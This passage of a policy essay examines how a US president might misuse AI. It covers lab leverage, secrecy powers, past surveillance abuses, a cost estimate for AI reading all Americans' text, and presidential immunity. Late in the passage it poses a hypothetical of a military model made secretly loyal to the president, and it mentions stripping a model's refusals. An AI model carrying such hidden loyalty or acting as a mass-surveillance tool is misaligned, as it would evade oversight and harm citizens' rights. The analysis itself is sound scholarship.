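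OpenAI's arrangement should leave the developer with more control, because a lab that runs the model in the cloud can maintain its own filters and, at least technically, cut off access. But that kind of control worries the Pentagon. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the features that would make a refusal effective could also help the government designate the company a supply-chain risk.

A lab can also refuse to supply the next model. The government's copy would fall behind within months, and officials would have a reason to negotiate, as they did over Mythos. This gives a lab influence over a president who needs its help for years, but it would be of little use against one who already had a capable model and planned to seize power within weeks.

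## Secrecy powers over AI research

The third premise is that a president could hide his demands on AI companies from Congress, the courts and the public. The companies would then be in the position of Yahoo, which had to fight a surveillance order in secret, rather than Apple, which could tell the public why it was refusing the FBI. Presidents have several secrecy powers, but most cover only the government's own information.

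### Classification and special access programmes

Presidents set the rules for classified information by executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, an official can classify information only after finding that its disclosure could damage national security. The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. An official could therefore classify a model that a lab trained for the Pentagon, but not one that the lab trained with its own money for its own customers.

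A lab that takes on classified work has to follow the government's security rules, and employees who do that work need clearances and must promise not to disclose what they learn. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking. However, the people who enforce that rule work for the president, who can also rewrite the order.

A special access programme restricts classified information more tightly than ordinary classification does, often to a list of named people. The Pentagon must report on its programmes to the defence committees in Congress, but for the most sensitive ones the defence secretary can choose to inform only the chairs and senior minority members. Almost everyone in Congress could be unaware of a military AI project run this way.

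### Nuclear information that is secret from its creation

Information is normally open until an official classifies it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear information is secret as soon as anyone creates it, even a private person who has never seen a government document. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that someone who communicates it with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to block the disclosure beforehand. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

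An AI model might do what the student did. Zhang and Henderson think that only the outputs of a closed model might be secret, because the developer can filter them. Filters are much harder to maintain on open weights, so they think the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training embedded the information in them. No court has ruled on this. If a court agreed that the weights were secret, an administration could use a concern about bomb designs to block the release of a general-purpose model, since nobody knows how to remove the nuclear knowledge cleanly.

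The Act doesn't cover AI research unrelated to nuclear technology. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a similar scheme for AI research and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise it.

### A patent secrecy order, step by step

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions in any field, but only if someone applies for a patent. For example, it would cover a way of training AI to find submarines from sonar recordings if an engineer applied to patent it. The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

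If the commissioner of patents thinks that publishing a patent application might harm national security, he lets the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other designated agencies inspect it. If any of them decides that publication would be harmful, it notifies the commissioner, who must then order secrecy, and no judge takes part in the process.

The engineer may not disclose the invention without permission, or apply to patent it abroad. If she deliberately discloses it, she faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and she could lose both the patent and any claim to compensation. The patent office continues to examine her application but won't grant the patent. According to the patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a milder type of order lets inventors make wide use of their technical data as long as they don't export it unlawfully.

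An order lasts one year, but the Navy can have it renewed indefinitely. The law also keeps orders in force throughout a war or declared national emergency, and for some months afterwards. The many emergencies now in force do not appear to trigger this extension, because a later law requires presidents to specify which emergency powers they are using, and the patent office describes the orders as lasting a year at a time.

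The engineer can petition to have the order changed or lifted, but the patent office forwards such petitions to the relevant defence agency. She can also appeal to the commerce secretary, who, like the agency, answers to the president. The patent office expects only about five petitions to lift an order each year.

Once the patent office tells her that it would have allowed the patent if not for the order, she can claim compensation from the Navy for the damage the order caused and for any use the government made of her invention. If they can't agree on a full settlement, the Navy can pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and she can sue for the rest. She may struggle to prove what the invention is worth because she has never been able to sell it.

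At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020, and rescinded 40. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the new ones. The figures don't show how many concern AI.

Few secrecy orders are likely to affect frontier models, because labs mostly keep their weights and training methods as trade secrets. A patent would normally require them to publish how an invention works. An order could block a patent on a chip or a sensor, but the government has nothing to review if a lab never applies for one. Labs guard their weights and methods even from the outside experts who test their models for safety. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* cites an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI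 wanted some control over what those experts publish. This secrecy makes a president's task easier, since labs already withhold much of the information he might want hidden.

### Withholding evidence from a court

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of a department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that the plane had carried secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report without any judge reading it. The report, which the Air Force declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no important secrets about the equipment.

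The state secrets privilege could stop a lab from proving that the government had misused its model. Suppose a company suspected that an agency had retrained its model to profile voters, and sued for breach of contract. If the only proof was in privileged records, the judge might have to dismiss the case. The privilege can't stop a lab from publishing research, however.

Prosecutors who charge someone with leaking may have to reveal more secrets to prove their case. Mark and Scher note that agencies therefore often deal with leaks internally. This gives whistleblowers some protection from prison, but not from losing their job or security clearance.

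### What the hydrogen bomb and encryption cases suggest

A government order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher treat that standard as the test for whether a prior restraint is allowed.

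The government came closest to meeting the legal standard for blocking publication in a 1979 case. Howard Morland had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on interviews and public information, but the Energy Department argued that the danger came from putting the pieces together. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Since no higher court reviewed the judge's decision, it doesn't bind other courts.

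In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, sued. A district court held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected speech, but said courts should consider what the code does when they judge the government's reasons for regulating it.

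An AI paper would therefore have strong protection. The government could cite actual explosions to argue that hydrogen bombs were dangerous, but Mark and Scher doubt that speculative harms from AI would justify a prior restraint. A president who wanted to stop a university from publishing a new training method would probably lose in court, unless he could show that publication would lead directly to a specific disaster.

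Weights are easier to restrict. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses them number by number. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the Ninth Circuit denied it protection, but the panel left that question open. Even if weights count as speech, a court might uphold a licensing law with clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. The unpublished framework for reviewing new models would be hard to defend on those terms.

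These cases protect people who want to publish, but they don't help the public if a lab is willing to keep its work secret or has agreed to by contract.

### Deeks's double black box

In Deeks's "double black box", secrecy hides a programme from outsiders, and even the officials running it may not know why its AI reached a particular decision. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes the consequences for oversight.

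Members of Congress might not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much it did without human control, or whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report. They might not even know which incidents to investigate. The executive's own lawyers would have trouble tracing the data used to train a system, especially if a contractor had trained it.

Judges face similar problems. The secret court that ruled against Yahoo sees the government's applications for surveillance but might not learn how often the AI behind them makes mistakes. Deeks expects the court to ask for this information. Patel is less sure and suggests that Congress require it.

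Secrecy matters more than the opacity of AI models. An inspector who can't explain a model's decisions can still count its errors on cases with known answers, but only with access to the model.

### Could a president hide the strongest model?

A president might want a secret model stronger than any public one. The government could train one, pay a lab to train one, or get exclusive use of one that a lab hadn't released. The labs may already have such models. In November 2026, Axios's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had systems far more advanced than their public ones, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*. People at the companies had discussed keeping the most advanced future models for internal use.

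The public also doesn't know exactly which companies give the government early access. The NSA's deputy director did not say which ones were taking part in the voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing a large secret training project. Running 100,000 H100 chips takes roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling. Suppliers would notice the chip orders, utilities the demand for power, and satellites could photograph the buildings. Colleagues might notice if well-known researchers left for jobs they couldn't describe. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A similar silence would reveal less today, since AI labs already publish little about their best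 models.

Using an existing model is much easier to hide than training a new one. A small group planning a seizure of power could run many copies of an existing model in part of a commercial data centre, without buying chips or hiring researchers. Even if outsiders noticed unusual demand for computing, they couldn't tell whether officials were looking for flaws in hospital software or planning to disrupt an election.

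### What should stay secret, and who should still know

There are good reasons to keep some AI research secret. A foreign government that stole a model's weights from a lab would get the finished model without paying to train it, and could make it stop refusing requests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, warned of AI espionage in October 2026 (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). A few days earlier, the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings, though the allegation is unproven.

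Details of dangerous capabilities can also deserve protection. If a model finds a way to shut down a power grid, publishing the method before engineers fix the flaw would help attackers. Secrecy about research worked in 1940, when physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Mark and Scher recount that German scientists wrongly concluded that it wouldn't, and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water, for their most important experiments.

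None of this requires hiding that a programme exists, which law authorises it, or what it may do to Americans. The government has released edited versions of surveillance court opinions, including many after the Snowden disclosures, without publishing its targets. Patel argues that this shows the government could reveal more about national security AI than people tend to assume. She suggests publishing summaries of the inventories that a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to make of their high-impact systems.

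Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security, require reports to Congress and create a joint committee to receive them. This would be a clear improvement, because the president would no longer decide whether Congress learned of these uses. But Patel points out that reporting rules for covert operations assume separate events, whereas an AI system may run all the time. Congress would have to decide which changes must be reported, such as a new use against Americans or the removal of a model's refusals.

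Deeks also suggests an expert board with access to classified information. The board could test systems that most members of Congress wouldn't know how to assess. But after *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire its members if the board were part of the executive branch, so it would offer more protection if it also had to report directly to Congress.

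## Past surveillance abuses and what AI would change

Presidents of both parties have overseen secret surveillance of Americans, which supports the fifth premise, that past administrations abused comparable powers. The best evidence on the early cases comes from a Senate committee that Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led in 1975 and 1976. Its staff read the agencies' files and questioned officials who had run the programmes.

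### COINTELPRO, 1956 to 1971

FBI director J. Edgar Hoover approved COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in 1956 to disrupt the Communist Party. He extended it to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and, in 1968, the New Left, which included much of the movement against the Vietnam War. The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) called the name a misnomer for "domestic covert action" and listed maintaining the existing social and political order among the programme's purposes.

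FBI agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They spread false rumours that loyal members of a group were informants, which could get someone killed. In 1969 they sent the leader of a Chicago street gang an unsigned letter claiming that the Black Panthers planned to have him murdered. The committee counted 2,370 approved actions. Nobody has a reliable count of the people affected, since many actions targeted whole organisations.

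The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. used similar methods. In October 1963 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, approved wiretaps on King's home and offices because the FBI claimed that one of King's advisers was a communist. Agents also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. In November 1964, weeks before King received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI mailed him a recording from those rooms with an anonymous letter, which he took as urging him to kill himself. Officials offered damaging material about him to journalists and clergy, and the campaign continued until his death in 1968.

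Hoover told several attorneys general about parts of COINTELPRO, but he ran it without asking for their approval. It became public because activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed its files to newspapers. Hoover ended the programme the next month. One of the stolen files contained the word COINTELPRO, and Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, sued the government to find out what it meant. He obtained the first documents in December 1973.

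In 1976 the attorney general, Edward Levi, issued guidelines that restricted FBI investigations of political groups, and Congress limited future FBI directors to ten years in office. The Senate and House also set up permanent intelligence committees. Levi's guidelines were weaker than a statute because attorneys general could revise them, and later ones loosened them.

### SHAMROCK and MINARET

In August 1945 the Army asked American telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' telegrams. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the companies agreed on condition that the attorney general protect them from lawsuits. In 1947 the defence secretary told them that President Truman approved, and that they wouldn't face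 prosecution while his administration lasted. They received the same assurance in 1949, with a warning that it couldn't bind later presidents, and apparently never sought another.

The NSA, which Truman created in 1952, inherited the arrangement, known as SHAMROCK, and received millions of telegrams, including nearly all the international ones Americans sent through two of the three companies. In later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The NSA never told the companies that it was studying Americans' messages as well as foreign ones.

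From the early 1960s the NSA also searched its intercepts for names on "watch lists" supplied by other agencies. In 1967, after requests from the Defense Department, the lists grew to include opponents of the Vietnam War and civil rights activists whom officials suspected of foreign links. The NSA formalised the system in 1969 as MINARET and told staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. Its director later testified that the lists had included about 1,200 Americans, plus 450 suspected drug traffickers. Between 1969 and 1973 the agency sent out about 2,000 reports on Americans. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign control of the protesters.

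MINARET ended because officials questioned it. A new NSA director, Lew Allen, suspended the reports in August 1973, and two months later the attorney general told him that the lists were of "questionable legality". SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975, by which time Senate staff had begun to investigate. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he and one colleague were assigned to investigate the NSA, and that an early lead came from CIA files about a New York office used to copy telegrams.

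Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the government now had to persuade a secret court that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. Before the act, the NSA's lawyers had told the committee that no statute controlled its interceptions.

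### Bulk collection of phone records

After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA phone records programme that Qwest refused to join. From 2006 the FISA court approved it under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant, because analysts couldn't find a suspect's unknown contacts without them. It also relied on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the numbers people dial, because callers reveal those numbers to the phone company.

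The records listed numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. An analyst with reasonable suspicion about one number could look at its contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each person had called 100 others, a single search could cover up to a million people.

The court heard only from the government and renewed its approval about every 90 days. No judge wrote an opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the programme until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had exposed it. USA Today had described the database in 2006, but Snowden supplied proof by leaking a court order that required a Verizon company to hand over records every day. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, had known about the programme but couldn't legally reveal it. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national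 intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then "not wittingly".

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. A majority of the board also thought that section 215 didn't authorise the programme, and the Second Circuit appeals court agreed in *ACLU v. Clapper* in May 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act, passed the next month, left the records with phone companies and let the NSA obtain them only with court approval for specific search terms. The NSA still collected more than 500 million call records from only 40 targets in 2017, and it later abandoned the new system.

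Some of this oversight has since weakened. In January 2025 President Trump fired the three Democrats on the board, leaving it without enough members to issue reports like the one from 2014.

### Section 702 and its lapse in 2026

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The government had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the government collects that message too. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

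A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had made 278,000 improper searches, according to *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (McBrien, 2023). The searches covered people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An analyst justified the donor search by claiming the campaign was a target of foreign influence, according to *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). Another opinion that year described improper searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief, according to *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (EPIC, 2023). These cases are less serious than COINTELPRO because the FBI opened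 no messages in some of the searches, and there is no evidence that it used the results to sabotage anyone.

The FBI said it had since fixed the problems, and in 2024 Congress required more approvals and training. Searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

That count may be incomplete. In March 2026 the FISA court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow a set of results to one American's messages without the approvals and records that a search requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the ruling was still secret in late October, although the law had required the administration to publish it, or a summary, by 13 September. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, claimed that more than 99 per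 cent of its searches followed the rules, but a compliance rate can't reveal abuses in searches that nobody logged. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration's reassurances conceal misuse.

Congress failed to agree on a renewal of Section 702 in 2026. Many members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, testified that the government shouldn't need a second approval to use information it had already collected lawfully, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). After two short extensions, the House rejected a third by 198 votes to 218 on 11 June. Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to Trump, was acting director of national intelligence. Section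 702 expired on 12 June.

Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an order for each target. Two Republican committee chairs had already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

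In November senior officials asked Congress to restore the law, and leading Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted it restored before their party took control of both chambers. More than two dozen civil society groups objected to putting the renewal in the annual defence bill, because members would not vote separately on a warrant. In early December the renewal was still undecided and the defence bill itself was in doubt, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Congress has therefore shown that it can refuse a president a surveillance power, although the refusal takes effect slowly.

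### Linked databases and purchased data

Section 702 concerns messages that intelligence agencies intercept, but the government holds far more information about Americans in ordinary tax, benefit and health files. The Privacy Act of 1974, another reform from the Watergate period, restricts how agencies share these files, with broad exceptions. In March 2025 Trump signed an order telling agencies to remove "information silos" and give designated officials access to unclassified records. The administration says that separate databases hide fraud and waste. This concern is reasonable, since an agency needs death records to stop payments to people who have died.

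Courts have reached mixed results on particular transfers:

- **Tax records.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the tax agency for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. The government argued that tax law allows disclosure for criminal investigations. In November 2025 a federal judge found that the transfer had broken the law and blocked more of them. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to block the underlying agreement in a separate case.
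- **Social Security records.** In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use these records while a lawsuit continued. The government had argued that they needed access to modernise systems and find fraud.
- **Medicaid records.** In December 2025 a judge allowed ICE to use basic details, such as addresses, from the health programme for people on low incomes, but not their medical information.

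The Social Security case also produced evidence of a political use. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court and disclosed that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server. It also disclosed that one of them had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The department hadn't established whether the group received any data.

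ICE has tools for using linked data. In April 2025 it agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps it choose people to deport and track their cases. In January 2026, 404 Media described another Palantir tool that maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be current. Palantir denies building a master database of Americans, and no public evidence proves that one exists. But officials don't need one if software can search several databases at once.

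Agencies also buy information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Federal agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't cover location data that any company could buy. In 2023 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they used such data. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

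### What it would cost to read everything

In the 1960s, the NSA could copy millions of telegrams, but it needed analysts to read them. The shortage of analysts still matters. In a 2025 trial over attempts to deport foreign students and academics who had supported Palestinians, a Homeland Security official testified that his office had received about 5,000 names and written reports on 100 to 200 of them. Managers had moved analysts from other work to write the reports. The judge ruled that the deportation policy violated the First Amendment, though the administration denied having such a policy.

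AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose each of 330 million people produces 10,000 tokens of messages, posts and emails a day:

10,000 × 330 million × 365 ≈ 1.2 quadrillion tokens a year

In 2025 Google listed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its small models, at $0.10 per million tokens of input. At that price, reading the whole country's text for a year would cost about $120 million. Writing a 100-token note on each person every day, at $0.40 per million tokens of output, would add about $5 million. Reading everything with a stronger model at $3 per million would cost $3.6 billion. But the government could use the small model to pick out 1 per cent of the text, and having the stronger model read that would add $36 million.

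People couldn't do this at any realistic price. At 250 words a minute, reading one person's daily text would take half an hour, so the government would need about 20 million readers working eight hours every day of the year. Existing computers could process all of this text, since Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The small model could read the 150,000 telegrams that NSA analysts reviewed each month for about $3, if each were 200 tokens long.

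The estimate covers only reading the text, not obtaining it, which would be the hardest part because much of it is encrypted or held by companies that could demand a warrant. It also omits storing the data, transcribing calls, working out which accounts belong to the same person, and running the model on secure computers. Mistakes would add to the cost. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, officials would need a large staff to check 330,000 false leads.

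AI would also make it easier to act on the information it found. FBI agents had to study a marriage before they could write a letter to break it up. A model could draft thousands of these letters, each based on the recipient's own messages, or prepare the paperwork to enforce every minor law against selected people. The civil society groups that opposed renewing Section 702 warned that AI makes it cheaper to reveal Americans' habits, associations and beliefs, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

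Existing rules may not cover this kind of reading. The limits on FBI searches under Section 702 apply when someone uses a term to retrieve an American's communications. An official could instead ask a model to read a whole collection and list the people organising protests. Because he hadn't entered anyone's name, he might argue that he hadn't searched for any American. The court's reported view of filters suggests that it would reject this argument, but Congress could settle the matter by treating any output about an identifiable American as the result of a search.

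### Did exposure depend on insiders?

All these programmes became public, and Congress, the courts or the agencies themselves restricted each of them. This is evidence that an administration cannot abuse surveillance indefinitely. But exposure was slow. SHAMROCK ran for 30 years and COINTELPRO for 15, and King died before the public learned what the FBI had done to him.

AI that doesn't leak would have prevented fewer of these disclosures than one might expect. Snowden was an insider, but he worked on computer systems, and an agency that replaced its analysts with AI would still need people for that work. Outsiders stole the COINTELPRO files, and Senate investigators uncovered most of the details of SHAMROCK. Justice Department reviewers found many of the improper Section 702 searches by checking search records, and the court made the findings public.

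These other routes also have weaknesses. Burglars today would find few useful papers in a small FBI office. Reviewers depend on complete logs, which is why the unlogged filters matter. People can rarely sue over surveillance they can't prove. Congress can demand files, but the Church Committee began after Watergate, when many members of both parties distrusted the executive.

The history is also better evidence of abuse by agencies than of presidents using surveillance to stay in power. Hoover ran COINTELPRO largely on his own authority, and the phone records programme, though illegal, seems to have targeted terrorists. But Lyndon Johnson had the FBI report on critics and on the 1964 Democratic convention, and in 1970 Richard Nixon approved a plan by an aide, Tom Huston, for burglaries, mail opening and wider electronic surveillance of domestic opponents.

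Nixon withdrew the Huston plan within days because Hoover objected. Hoover had ordered similar methods himself, and his main concern seems to have been that the FBI would take the blame if the public found out. Nixon needed the FBI's agents to carry out the plan, so Hoover's self-interest was enough to stop it. A president whose AI systems could do much of the work would depend less on the head of an agency, and could give the task to any official willing to run those systems.

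## Whether a president could be punished for misusing AI

J. Edgar Hoover opposed the Huston plan largely because he expected the FBI to take the blame. The threat of prison could similarly deter officials today, and perhaps presidents. The sixth premise is that this threat is too weak, and the best evidence for that is a 2024 Supreme Court ruling.

In August 2023 a federal grand jury charged Donald Trump with four crimes over his attempts to overturn the 2020 election. He was the first former president to be prosecuted for his conduct in office. Trump claimed immunity, and on 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, largely in his favour.

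### What the Supreme Court decided

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president's immunity from criminal prosecution depends on the kind of power he was using.

| Conduct | Immunity from prosecution | Examples in the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Core constitutional powers | Absolute | Granting pardons, firing senior appointees, directing Justice Department investigations |
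| Other official acts | At least presumptive | Discussing the vice president's official duties with him |
| Unofficial acts | None | Possibly speaking as a candidate or party leader |

To overcome presumptive immunity, prosecutors must show that applying the criminal law to the act would pose no "dangers of intrusion" on the executive branch's authority and functions. The Court did not decide whether this immunity should be absolute too.

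An act counts as official unless it is "manifestly or palpably beyond" the president's authority. Judges may not consider his motives, or treat an act as unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a law that applies to everyone. According to the indictment, Trump wanted the Justice Department to conduct sham investigations of election fraud, and threatened to replace the acting attorney general for resisting. Roberts held that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution for this conduct, even if the investigations were shams.

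The ruling also bars prosecutors from using testimony or private records from a president or his advisers about an immune act, even to prove a crime he committed in a private capacity. In a bribery case, they could use public records to show that he performed the official act, and other evidence to show what he demanded in return. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined most of the opinion, did not join this part because she thought it would hamstring such cases.

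Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution gives members of Congress immunity for their speeches and debates but gives presidents none. The Constitution also says that an official whom the Senate has convicted can still face criminal charges. She thought "presumptive" immunity would be absolute in practice, since almost any prosecution over an official act intrudes on the executive to some degree. By her reading of the majority's ruling, a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a rival, or organised a military coup, would be immune.

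Roberts replied that the Constitution has no "separation of powers clause" either, and that the passage on convicted officials doesn't specify whether their official acts can be crimes. He accused the dissenters of "fear mongering" with extreme hypotheticals and pointed out that the Court had sent most of the allegations back to the trial judge. But he didn't say that a president who organised a coup could be prosecuted.

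### Three invented cases

Suppose a president orders the NSA to have an AI model read Americans' messages and profile opposition politicians. The order is almost certainly official, because he supervises the agency and judges can't consider his political motive. Lawyers would disagree about whether it falls within his core powers. Roberts lists overseeing intelligence gathering among a president's responsibilities, but doesn't say that Congress has no power over it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already makes some unauthorised surveillance a crime. A prosecutor would therefore argue that the immunity is only presumptive, and the president's lawyers would answer that prosecuting him would make his successors afraid to give intelligence orders.

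He would be safer from prosecution if he told the FBI to open a criminal investigation of each politician and to use the same model, because the ruling gives presidents absolute immunity for directing investigations. If the agency built its profiles only from data it had bought, there might be no crime to prosecute.

In the second case, the president has Pentagon officials press a lab to make a model the military is buying secretly loyal to him. Buying military AI is official business, but the Court said that judges may still find that a president acted on mere "individual will", as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. A prosecutor would argue that no president has authority to make the military's equipment obey him personally. The defence would say that he only wanted it to obey its commander-in-chief, and that any other reading requires judges to examine his motives. The prosecutor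 would have the better argument if the model was to go on obeying him after he left office, because it would then be clear from the instruction itself that the loyalty was to him personally.

The limits on evidence might keep the president's conversations with the defence secretary out of court, but the lab's engineers could probably testify about what officials asked them to build, because they aren't his advisers. If he had also threatened the lab with a criminal investigation, he would probably be immune from prosecution for the threat.

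The third case is the easiest. A president's campaign staff use AI to fake a recording of his opponent taking a bribe, and a campaign lawyer gives it to the FBI as genuine. Faking evidence for a campaign is unofficial, so the president would have no immunity for ordering it. Proving that he knew about the forgery could still be difficult. If he admitted this to the attorney general while they discussed investigating the opponent, the jury might never hear about the conversation.

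Lawyers would also disagree about whether he could face charges for playing the recording in a televised address. Roberts thought that most of a president's public statements were official, but that a president might sometimes speak as a candidate. In March 2026 a federal trial judge, Amit Mehta, treated Trump's speech before the attack on the Capitol as campaign activity, according to The New Republic's *Trump Suffers His Fourth—and Worst—Legal Blow in Just Hours*. The ruling let police officers and Democratic politicians continue a lawsuit against him. Prosecutors could use it as an analogy, but it concerns civil liability and doesn't bind other judges.

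### How the ruling has fared since

No court has applied the test in a full criminal trial. Prosecutors removed the Justice Department allegations from Trump's election indictment in August 2024. They dropped the case after he won that November, because the department doesn't prosecute sitting presidents.

The administration has tried to use the ruling well beyond criminal cases. ABC News' *After sweeping SCOTUS presidential immunity ruling, Trump wields it broadly* found that nearly a third of the administration's 29 emergency applications to the Supreme Court cited Roberts's opinion, for example to defend firing officials and sending troops into cities. As of that review, published before the decision in *Slaughter*, the justices hadn't relied on the immunity ruling in any decision for the administration since January 2025, and they had rejected some of the arguments based on it, including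 one for deploying the National Guard in Chicago. Law360's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To Upend $83M Carroll Verdict* reports that Trump has since cited the ruling in asking the Court to overturn an $83.3 million verdict against him for defaming the writer E. Jean Carroll.

### What protects the people who carry out orders

The ruling gives no immunity to a president's subordinates. An analyst who knowingly ran illegal surveillance could go to prison, as several of Nixon's aides did after Watergate. But subordinates have other protections.

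A pardon is the strongest protection a president can give officials who break the law for him. He can pardon someone for a federal crime before prosecutors bring charges, and he has absolute immunity from prosecution for granting it. In 1992 George H. W. Bush pardoned Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, before his trial over the Iran-Contra affair. On 20 January 2025 Joe Biden pardoned relatives and officials who faced no charges, and Trump pardoned most of the people convicted over the Capitol attack. A pardon can't cover future crimes, so an official who breaks the law in return for a promised pardon has to trust the president to grant it afterwards.

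An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel can protect officials even after the president's term ends. In 2002 the office approved harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding. In 2009 the Obama administration, which rejected that advice, said it wouldn't prosecute CIA officers who had followed it in good faith. This is fair to an officer who can't check the law himself, but it means a president's own appointees can protect people who carry out an illegal programme.

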